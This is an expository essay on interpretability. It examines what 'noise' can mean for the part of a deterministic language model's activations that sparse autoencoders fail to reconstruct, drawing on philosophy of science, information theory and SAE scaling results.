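# What "noise" can mean in the activations of a deterministic neural network

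## What are activations, and what is left when they are explained?

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one position of its input. Much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their internals, consists of splitting activations into parts that a person can understand. These parts never quite add up to the original activation. Researchers often call the difference "noise", although a trained network computes its activations without any random step.

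### Activations and features

Most of this work concerns language models built as transformers. Such a model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then works on these vectors in turn. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$. The layer computes an update from them and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

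The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probability of each next token. A forward pass is one run through all these steps with the weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. TinyLlama, the main test model in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), has 22 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An activation, written $x$ from here on, is the set of numbers at one point in a forward pass, often the residual stream after a particular layer.

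A single entry of $x$ seldom means anything by itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents a feature, some property of the input, as a direction in the space of possible activations. Typical features, in a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". If several features are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and each has its direction $w_i$, the activation is their weighted sum:

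$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

This is a hypothesis, supported by a good deal of evidence. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from features to activations is linear, since a property like "is written in French" depends on the input in a complicated way. They also consider three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any.

A network may have more features to represent than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues propose that it then stores them in superposition, along directions that overlap slightly. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own, an effect they call interference.

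### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The directions $w_i$ are unlabeled, and nobody knows how many there are. To estimate them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, on many activations from the first. An SAE has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the first network.

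Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. The encoder turns the activation into one number per latent:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly the activation points towards one latent, the vectors $b$ are learned offsets, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving latents:

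$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small, on average over the activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstructions $\hat{x}$, and $S$ penalises the use of many latents. SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty ($S = 0$). A JumpReLU SAE keeps only the entries that exceed a learned threshold, and $S$ adds a fixed penalty for each entry it keeps.

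Without the demand for sparsity the exercise would be empty. A dictionary whose directions span the whole space can rebuild any activation exactly from a dense mixture of latents, and the mixture would be no easier to understand than the activation. Using few latents gives each one a chance of meaning something, at the cost of a possible shortfall. That shortfall is the remainder:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

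Engels and colleagues call it SAE error and, in their title, dark matter.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same three directions, all offsets are zero, and the SAE keeps only the largest entry (TopK with $k = 1$). For the activation $x = (3, 1)$, the entries are 3, 2.6 and −3, so the SAE keeps the 3 and drops the other two. The reconstruction is 3 · (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). Adding 2.25 times the first direction to 1.25 times the second would give (3, 1) exactly, but this SAE can use only one latent.

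### Measuring the remainder

Three measures recur throughout the literature. One is L0, the average number of latents that an SAE uses per activation, which is 1 in the example. Engels and colleagues used SAEs with an L0 of about 60 in many of their comparisons. These SAEs were trained on the open language model Gemma 2 9B, and one has a dictionary of about 16,000 latents.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) sets the size of the remainder against the spread of the activations themselves:

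$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that returned $\bar{x}$ for every input would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. If we add a second activation, (−3, −1), to the example, the SAE uses its third latent and returns (−3, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, −1). The two activations average to (0, 0), each lies at a squared distance of 10 from that average, and each remainder has a squared length of 1, so the FVU is 1/10. In practice the averages cover far more activations, and Engels and colleagues drew about 247,000 from 300 passages.

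FVU weights all directions equally, but the later layers of a network may depend heavily on one direction and hardly at all on another. Downstream loss accounts for this difference. To measure it, the experimenter replaces $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ during the forward pass, runs the remaining layers and measures how well the network still predicts the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 for some token, the loss on it rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

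### What "deterministic" covers

With the weights and the input fixed, the forward pass gives the same activation every time. A trained SAE is also a fixed function, so the remainder is repeatable too. For example, the activation (3, 1) always leaves (0, 1). Randomness does enter at other stages of a network's training or use.

- Before training starts, the training program fills the weights with random numbers, and it feeds in the training data in a random order. A different seed (the number that fixes these choices) yields a different trained network.
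- Some networks train with dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of the activations to zero at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off once training is over.
- An SAE has random starting weights and a random data order of its own.
- When a language model writes text, a sampling step usually draws the next token at random according to the predicted probabilities.

Sampling is the randomness that chatbot users notice, but it happens after the activations of that forward pass have been computed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe how the model first computes the logits and a separate algorithm then turns them into a token. With a fixed seed, that algorithm is deterministic too. In their tests, a second party who re-ran the model with the same seed reproduced over 98% of the tokens. A sampled token does affect later activations, but only by changing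 the input to the next forward pass.

The tokens that failed to match point to a subtler source of variation, rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which a single rounding can shift a number by up to about 0.4%, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the sum starts with 1.0, each small number is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result stays at 1.0. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the result up to the next number, about 1.008. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

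Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes from one run to another. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, the order in which parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) do their work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the main cause is instead the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. As evidence against the thread scheduling explanation, the engineers multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. The batch size affects how the software divides up each long sum, and it changes with how busy the server is. A user who repeats a question can therefore get different results, even though the computation would repeat exactly under the same load.

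Later measurements mostly support the engineers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several language models repeatedly with the same GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing the work. The results were identical to the last bit, except with some routines for models whose weights are compressed to integers. In those routines, parallel threads add into the same memory cell in whatever order they finish, so the outputs varied from run to run. For the ordinary case, Cankaya also built a CPU emulator that predicts the GPUs' intermediate results bit by bit, including rounding.

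So "deterministic" has to mean that the hardware, software, number format and batch size are fixed, as well as the weights and input. In mixture-of-experts models, only some parts of the network process each token, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that capacity limits can make the choice of parts depend on the other texts in the batch. None of these conditions involves a random draw, and an experimenter can hold all of them constant.

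### Could rounding be the remainder?

Rounding is still worth checking as a candidate for the "noise", because its effects on text can look large. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, always picking the most probable token. The two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

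Small numerical differences can change which token a model chooses when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs chose different words, so their inputs differed from then on. Du and colleagues likewise found that runs diverged mostly at steps where the top two tokens had almost the same score, and that the rounding error accumulated in the layers was about as large at steps where the chosen token stayed the same.

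The activations themselves change very little. *TTrace* (2025), a work on finding bugs in the software that trains large models, derives an expected relative rounding error for an activation of roughly the number of layers times the machine epsilon, the largest relative error of a single rounding (about 0.004 in BF16). In its measurements on BF16 models of up to 128 layers, the error grew more slowly than that and stayed within a small multiple of the epsilon. If that multiple is five, the relative error is 0.02, and its square, the quantity to compare with an FVU, is 0.0004.

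Cankaya's figures are less favourable. A major update of the numerical software moved the activations by 1 to 5% of their length, or 0.0001 to 0.0025 of their squared length. Published SAEs commonly leave an FVU of 0.1 or more, at least 40 times the larger figure. The comparison is rough because FVU divides by the variance of the activations, which is smaller than their squared length when the activations share a large common average. If the variance were only a tenth of the squared length, the larger figure would rise to 0.025, still a quarter of an FVU of 0.1. So even if an SAE could rebuild none of the rounding error, most of what it leaves unexplained would have to come from somewhere else.

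### A noise term without a source of noise

Even so, the literature routinely writes the activation as

$$x = \sum_i a_i w_i + \text{noise}$$

or in words to that effect. Shi and colleagues list a leftover term in their notation and gloss it as "residual (unmodeled structure or noise)". Elhage and colleagues use "noise" and "interference" side by side for the overlap between features. Engels and colleagues take up a conjecture by Gao and colleagues, who had found that the error of SAEs seems to level off above zero as the dictionaries grow, and who suggested that the activations may contain a component with denser structure than ordinary features, with Gaussian noise as the example.

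In this notation, the activation from the small example is (3, 1) = 3 · (1, 0) + noise, where the noise is the vector (0, 1) on every run. In a real network, too, the same multiplications and additions produce both the remainder and the rest of the activation, without any random sampling.

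## What can noise mean where nothing is random?

In a deterministic network, the remainder is not drawn at random, but it can still be noise in four senses. It is statistical noise if a fitted model leaves it over, computational noise if no observer can predict it, algorithmic noise if no short description reproduces it, and functional noise if it makes no difference to whatever the investigator is studying. Random processes usually produce noise in all four senses at once, but in a deterministic system the remainder can be noise in one sense and not in another.

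### Statistical noise: what a model leaves over

In the statistical sense, noise is the part of the data that a chosen model does not fit. The activations of a network with fixed weights can contain such noise because the researcher draws the inputs at random. A particular person's height is a fixed number, but the height of someone picked at random from a town is a random variable with an average and a spread. Similarly, the activation at a randomly chosen position in a collection of texts has a mean and a variance, and so does the part of it that an SAE fails to reconstruct. FVU is the variance of that unreconstructed part divided by the variance of the activation.

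Laboratory measurements contain the same kind of noise. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), the philosophers Bogen and Woodward distinguish data from phenomena, the stable facts for which data are evidence. For example, the melting of lead at about 327 °C is a phenomenon, and the data are thermometer readings, which scatter around that value even when the equipment works properly. Each reading depends on the purity of the sample, the gap between the metal and the sensor, when the observer notices the change, and other conditions that nobody fully controls. If these small causes act independently, add up, are roughly equal in size and raise the reading as often as they lower it, the readings roughly follow a normal distribution and their mean is a good estimate of the melting point. A theory of molecular structure can explain the melting point, but according to Bogen and Woodward no single theory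 could explain each reading.

This works even if none of the small causes is random. It depends on assumptions about independence and symmetry, which can be false. Someone who treats an SAE's remainder as scatter around the "true" features makes the same assumptions, usually without checking them.

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, raised a more basic objection, that data do not come divided into pattern and noise. Any function of time, however irregular, equals a simple wave plus whatever is left:

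$$F(t) = (a \sin \omega t + b \cos \omega t) + R(t)$$

The same data also equal any other pattern plus a different remainder. Measurements of the orbit of Mars contain a circle with a lot of noise, an ellipse with less, and a very complicated curve with none. Noise in this sense is only "the purely mathematical discrepancy between a given pattern and a data set", and it remains even after the investigator has corrected every measurement error.

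McAllister used this against Bogen and Woodward, who hold that phenomena are few and exist independently of investigators. He argued that they can't get a short list by requiring patterns to be stable or simple, because infinitely many patterns meet either requirement and each is present in the data at some noise level. They must also set a maximum noise level. A maximum of zero leaves only the curve that repeats the data exactly. The investigator has to choose any other maximum, and so helps to decide which phenomena there are. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated and defended the original distinction between the two.

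Whoever is right about phenomena in general, McAllister's point about noise levels applies to SAEs. In the earlier example of the activation (3, 1), using one latent leaves a residual of (0, 1), and using two leaves no residual. The designer chooses the number of latents per activation and the size of the dictionary, and until both are fixed, there is no answer to how much of an activation is noise in the statistical sense.

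In an earlier work, Woodward compared detecting a phenomenon to adjusting a faulty radio until the station comes through. McAllister replied that patterns in data do not come labelled as the thing to look for, as a broadcast does. A network, unlike the lead example, lets an experimenter delete a candidate pattern from the activation, run the remaining layers and see what changes. The result is a kind of label, although somebody still has to decide how large a change must be to count.

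### Computational noise: what an observer cannot exploit

In the computational sense, what counts as noise depends on the limits of the observer's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, the message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to everyone else.

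To capture this, Xu and colleagues specify a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer may use. The observer sees $A$ and has to predict $B$. Each rule $f$ turns $A$ into a probability distribution over the possible values of $B$, and the observer's uncertainty is the average loss of the best rule in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_A(B)\big]$$

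The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing $A$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid A)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, the usable information can be close to zero even when $A$ determines $B$ completely. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a common encryption scheme. Both have the same Shannon information about the topic of the text, for example, but ordinary language-processing rules can extract almost none of it from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, although no computation on a message can increase its Shannon information.

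A simpler case shows the same effect. Let $u$ and $v$ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let $B = uv$. An observer who can only add multiples of $u$ and $v$ does best by always predicting 0, which explains none of the variance of $B$. An observer who can multiply them predicts $B$ exactly. So the same number $B$ is pure noise to the first observer and contains no noise for the second.

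This definition includes FVU as a special case. Xu and colleagues prove that if the observer may use only linear rules with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information equals the variance explained by linear regression. An SAE's decoder is a linear rule of this kind, apart from an offset, and it predicts the activation $x$ from the latents $z$. If it is the best such rule for those latents, then

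$$\text{FVU} = 1 - \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to x)}{\text{total variance of } x}$$

and if it is not the best, FVU is higher. FVU thus measures what is noise to one narrow observer, who sees only the latents and may only scale and add. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point for the internal representations of networks: *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold much total information and little usable information. An observer with more latents or with better rules may find structure in the same remainder.

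A pseudorandom number generator produces noise of this kind by design. It is a short deterministic program that starts from a seed and returns numbers with no visible pattern. Dennett (1991) remarks in *Real Patterns* that anyone given the program can reproduce its supposedly random series exactly. Without the program and the seed, the series is noise for most practical purposes.

### Algorithmic noise: what has no shorter description

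Dennett asks when a pattern counts as real, and he uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no description much shorter than the series itself specifies it exactly. This definition doesn't depend on an observer, because a short description makes a series non-random even if nobody ever finds it.

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description that uses it is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, and the rows line up to form five black bars. He printed several versions with different proportions of wrong dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, sending "the bars, except for these dots" is much shorter, since about 10 bits are enough to name one dot among 900. If 225 dots are wrong, such a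 list would take over 2,000 bits. A better code numbers all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and sends only the number for the actual set of wrong dots. That takes about 725 bits, so the bars still save roughly 175 bits, minus the small number needed to describe them. With half of the dots wrong, the saving disappears.

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had proposed a general version of this split in 1974. *Meaningful Information* summarises his idea as a separation of data into meaningful information, which is a model, and meaningless information, which is noise. A model here is a finite set $S$ of strings that contains the data string $s$. Its complexity $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the set. Picking out $s$ from the set then takes about $\log_2 |S|$ more bits. Kolmogorov's structure function, the subject of Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's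 Structure Functions and Model Selection*, gives the smallest number of these extra bits for each limit $\alpha$ on the complexity of the model:

$$h_s(\alpha) = \min_{S} \{ \log_2 |S| : s \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha \}$$

For the picture with 225 wrong dots, a model with an extremely short description can only be the set "all pictures of 900 dots", and picking the picture out of that set takes 900 bits. A slightly longer description can specify "the bars with 225 wrong dots", which reduces the 900 bits to 725. If the wrong dots have no pattern of their own, each further bit of description removes at most about one of those 725, so the model has already captured all the structure in the picture. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the remaining bits "accidental information", which is noise in the algorithmic sense.

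Dennett's wrong dots, however, came from a pseudorandom generator. If the generator and its seed fit into 300 bits, a model of slightly more than 300 bits reproduces the whole picture, and none of the 725 bits of noise remain. The dots are still noise in the computational sense for a reader who lacks the program, but they are not noise in the algorithmic sense for anyone. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a string, so nobody can certify that a given string is noise in the algorithmic sense, though one short description is enough to show that it isn't.

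### Activations have a short description

For activations, such a description exists. It consists of the network's weights, the program that runs the network, and the input text.

The open language model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, activations of 2,304 numbers, and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team. Assuming each number is stored in 16 bits, the activation for one token at one layer takes 2,304 × 16 = 36,864 bits. Identifying one token among 256,128 takes about 18 bits, because $2^{18}$ is 262,144. Anyone who has the model can replace the 36,864 bits with those 18, which is about 2,000 times fewer.

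The model itself takes space too. The report gives 590,118,912 parameters for the table that turns tokens into vectors (exactly 256,128 × 2,304) and 2,024,517,888 for everything else. Together that is about 2.61 billion numbers, or 41.8 billion bits. The number $N$ of tokens after which this investment pays for itself satisfies

$$N \times (36{,}864 - 18) = 41.8 \text{ billion}$$

which gives about 1.1 million tokens. Storing the activations of all 26 layers brings the figure down to about 44,000. The program that runs the model, including the exact rounding behaviour of the hardware, adds a little to the bill, but it is small next to five gigabytes of weights.

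The same is true of the remainder, though computing it also requires the SAE. An SAE with 16,000 latents has about 74 million numbers in its two matrices, which adds 3% to the weights and raises the break-even point to just under 1.2 million tokens. Beyond that length, the sequence of remainders can be described in far less space than it takes to list, so under a literal reading of the algorithmic definition, the remainder is not noise.

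This argument applies only to long runs of activations from continuous text. An activation depends on all the tokens before it, so a single activation more than about 2,048 tokens into its text takes fewer bits to store directly than the text does, even for someone who already has the model. The sample must also be large. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 2.6 million tokens, roughly ten times the 247,000 activations from which Engels and colleagues computed their figures. Whether to count the weights depends on the question. Suñé and Martínez base their criterion for real patterns on conditional complexity, the length of the shortest description for someone who already has certain other information. This conditional version suits a researcher who studies a network, because they already have its weights, and there is then no break-even point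 to reach.

The short description "run the model and subtract" is exact, but it does not help anyone understand the remainder. An SAE is useful because its dictionary is a different kind of description, and researchers who call the remainder noise probably mean that no description of that kind captures it. That claim is about a restricted set of models, so it belongs to the computational sense.

The length of a description also depends on whether it has to reproduce the actual remainder or only match its statistics. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's books, points out that randomness is highly compressible when only the statistics have to match. For example, one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. To imitate a Gaussian remainder in Gemma 2 2B, a program needs only its mean and its covariance matrix, which has about 2.7 million distinct entries, a thousandth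 of the size of the weights. The program would generate remainders with the right overall statistics, but they would be wrong for any particular token. The suggestion that SAE errors contain Gaussian noise is a hypothesis about statistics, so it can be true even though an exact description exists.

### Functional noise: what makes no difference

In the functional sense, a component is noise if it makes no difference to the outcome that matters. Write $g$ for the computation that the rest of the network performs on an activation. The remainder $e$ is then functional noise if

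$$g(x) \approx g(x - e)$$

for the activations that actually occur. Suppose the next layer in the small example reads only the first number and doubles it. It returns 6 for the activation (3, 1) and 6 for the reconstruction (3, 0), so the remainder makes no difference. If the next layer instead subtracts three times the second number from the first, it returns 0 for the activation and 3 for the reconstruction. The remainder is the same vector (0, 1) in both cases, and only the later computation has changed.

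The outcome that matters may also be one the investigator cares about. Dennett describes three attitudes towards noise. People may want every detail reproduced, care that there is noise but not where it falls, or ignore it. He illustrates the second with a sentence about copy-editing that he filled with misspellings. He wanted the printer to keep the errors but did not care which ones they were.

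McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, treats all noise in this way. After an investigator has subtracted a pattern, the rest is the part of the data "not currently of interest". His main example is the height of the sea surface. The rotation of the Earth raises the sea at the equator about 20 kilometres above its level at the poles. Uneven masses in the crust and mantle make it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in density produce smaller variations, such as the 0.2 metres by which the Pacific end of the Panama Canal exceeds the Atlantic end. An oceanographer who studies the effect of rotation will treat the other variations as noise, including those that a colleague studies to learn about currents. *Noise in the World* (2022) describes how the neuroscientist György Buzsáki drew conclusions about brain function by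 analysing the noise in electrical recordings, without extracting a signal from it.

In the functional sense, "noise" can therefore mean what the network ignores or what the researcher ignores, and the two are easy to confuse in interpretability. A researcher looking for a latent for "mentions a dog" may reasonably ignore the remainder even if the later layers use it. If removing the remainder raises downstream loss, that is evidence that they do.

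### Noise at one level of description

Dennett uses the Game of Life to show how a deterministic system can have noise in some sense. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, keeps its state if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. Anyone who applies this rule cell by cell can predict the grid perfectly, with "no noise, no uncertainty, no probability less than one".

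Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a five-cell shape that travels diagonally across the grid, and an eater is a shape that destroys a glider in four steps. Tracking gliders and eaters takes much less work than computing every cell, and it usually predicts correctly how a large configuration will develop. It sometimes fails because stray cells run into a glider and break it, and this noise appears only when we track gliders instead of individual cells.

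Going from a network's arithmetic to a description in terms of features is a similar step. The usual equation, which writes an activation as a sum of features plus noise, is compatible with two accounts of the network. In one, which Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a hidden process produces a clean pattern and other processes add disturbances to it. Dennett's dot pictures were made this way. Dennett himself argues that order can also emerge from many small causes together, with no clean version of it anywhere. A network might fit either account. Some layers could write exact feature directions into the residual stream and others could disturb them, or the features could be approximate regularities from the start. In the second case, there would be no clean activation for a better SAE to recover.

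Two observers can also divide the same data into pattern and noise differently without either being wrong. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and errs only 5% of the time. Both make money, and Jones may make more because his system is easier to use and lets him place more bets. A small SAE and a large one are in a similar position if the large one has latents for part of what the small one leaves out of its reconstruction.

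McAllister accepts that many patterns are real but rejects description length as the test of which ones are. Whether a pattern shortens the description of some data depends on what else is in the data, so an experimenter could change the other causes at work and make a real pattern shorten the description less than a spurious one. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world, because something must have caused each component. This holds in a network, where the forward pass produces every component of every activation, so having a cause cannot distinguish signal from noise there.

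### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced a similar question. People and animals respond differently from trial to trial even when the experimenter keeps the stimulus as constant as possible, and in many models this variability comes from noise in the brain. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) proposed another major source, suboptimal inference, in which the brain uses a rule that is not the best one to draw conclusions from its evidence. In their view, this helps explain why variability appears to be larger on the sensory side than on the motor side.

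A fixed rule can produce answers that look noisy. As a simplified example, suppose someone judges the tilt of a line on a screen, and the screen's brightness always shifts the answer slightly. If the brightness drifts during the experiment and nobody records it, the answers will scatter. An experimenter who knew the rule and the brightness could predict each answer.

Later work supported the idea. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reported that Wyart, Devauchelle, Koechlin and Drugowitsch had identified inference as the main source of behavioural variability, whereas earlier studies had pointed to sensory noise or randomness in the choice of action. The lab later described how variability can come from suboptimal assumptions rather than genuine neuronal noise (Drugowitsch Lab, 2020). Both sources are short notices by the researchers themselves.

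The comparison with SAEs is useful but imperfect. Brains may well contain real randomness, so neuroscientists have to work out how much of the variability comes from each source. A network run under constant conditions has no random variability. The faulty inference also happens in a different place. Beck and colleagues placed it in the brain, the system under study. With an SAE, it happens in the researcher's instrument, whose encoder has to infer from the activation alone which features are present and how strongly. Its errors look like scatter in the activations but are entirely repeatable.

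### Origin, function and observer

Every remainder is noise under the statistical definition by construction, and none is noise under the algorithmic definition if the text is long enough, so a researcher learns little about a particular SAE from either definition. The interpretability literature offers more specific explanations, which address different questions.

Calling the remainder "interference" or "introduced error" makes a claim about its origin. Interference comes from other features that share dimensions with the ones the SAE has found, while introduced error comes from the SAE itself. Calling the remainder "unused" makes a claim about its function, that the rest of the network would do the same without it. Calling it "unresolved" makes a claim about the observer, that this SAE misses structure a better method would find.

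One remainder can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose the network produced the activation (3, 1) from two features, with strengths 2.25 and 1.25 along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap, so reading off the first feature gives 2.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 3, of which 0.75 is interference. The SAE with one latent attributes all 3 to the first feature and leaves (0, 1), the part of the second feature that does not overlap with the first. This remainder comes from a second feature that shares a dimension with the first. It is also unresolved, since a method that can use both directions would account for it completely. If the next layer reads only the first number, the remainder is also unused.

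Each of these answers can change without the others. If the next layer read the second number, the network would be using the remainder, but where the remainder comes from and whether a better method could find it would stay the same. So an experiment in which downstream loss barely rises is not evidence against interference. Similarly, a larger dictionary that absorbs part of the remainder does not show that the network uses that part.

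## How large is the remainder, and how much of it can be predicted?

A larger dictionary absorbs part of the remainder, and the idea that the rest might be noise began with a measurement of how quickly the remainder shrinks as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs of increasing size, up to 16 million latents, on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and a series of OpenAI models ending with GPT-4. Their error measure amounts to the FVU.

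### A floor under the error

Errors of this kind usually fall as a power of the number of latents $N$. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{FVU}(N) = \alpha N^{\beta} + c$$

with a negative exponent $\beta$. If the constant $c$ were zero, a large enough dictionary could push the error as low as anyone liked. The curves fitted substantially better with a positive constant, which acts as a floor.

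The error floor was unexpected because an SAE only has to reconstruct its own input. A language model can't avoid some error when predicting the next word, since text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent.

They suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, down to pure Gaussian noise, and that the error falls more slowly for less structured components. To test SAEs on such noise, they trained some on vectors of 768 random Gaussian numbers and measured an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on activations of a similar size from GPT-2 small.

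With an exponent of −0.26, doubling the dictionary removes about 16% of the error, and a dictionary 14 times as large halves it. With −0.04, doubling removes less than 3%, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 34 million times as large. The error on noise would therefore look constant over any range of sizes that a laboratory can train, and a mixture of ordinary features and noise would produce the bend that Gao and colleagues saw in the curve. Anything else that SAEs learn very slowly, such as an enormous number of very rare features, would also produce it. Gao and colleagues did not claim to understand the floor fully.

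The height of the floor is uncertain too. In a joint fit for GPT-4 over the number of latents and the number $k$ in use at once, the floor is

$$c(k) = e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

which gives 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.17 for $k = 256$. In the conference version, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), the error for GPT-4 follows $0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the computation spent on the SAE as a fraction of the computation spent on training GPT-4. This floor is about half as high, and the curve approaches it very slowly. By this formula, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15. Both floors are extrapolations, and they describe one training method. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error at the same $k$.

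### Predicting the remainder with a linear map

Engels and colleagues studied the remainder vector to find out what lies below the floor. They used 329 publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 positions of each 1,024-token passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

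In the main experiment, they looked for the matrix $B$ and offset $b$ that best predict the remainder from the activation:

$$e \approx Bx + b$$

The prediction's $R^2$, the share of the variance it accounts for, ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0.

In their abstract, Engels and colleagues summarise this as "about half" of the remainder. Shi and colleagues caution that the score is an average over the entries of the vector, which can differ from the share of total variance predicted. Suppose the remainder has two entries, with variances 9 and 1, and a linear map predicts 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average score is 50%, but the map accounts for only 26% of the total variance.

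In another experiment, Engels and colleagues predicted only the squared length of the remainder, which measures how badly the SAE did on that activation. A weighted sum of the entries of $x$ accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance according to their main results, and over 90% according to the abstract. This share was low in the first few layers, reached 80% to 95% in the middle of the network and dropped steeply in the last layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did worse, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

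Large and small SAEs also had high error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. Analysts who treat the remainder as scatter usually assume that its size does not depend on what is being measured. These results contradict that assumption.

SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the linear predictions. In the Gemma SAEs, the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the map only restored the missing length, its predictions would point almost exactly along $x$, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

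### What a successful prediction means

A trained SAE is a fixed function, so anyone who has it can compute the remainder exactly from the activation, with an $R^2$ of 100%, whatever the remainder consists of. Calling the remainder predictable from the activation is therefore informative only if the predictor is restricted. Here the predictor was linear, like the linear observer in the theory of usable information.

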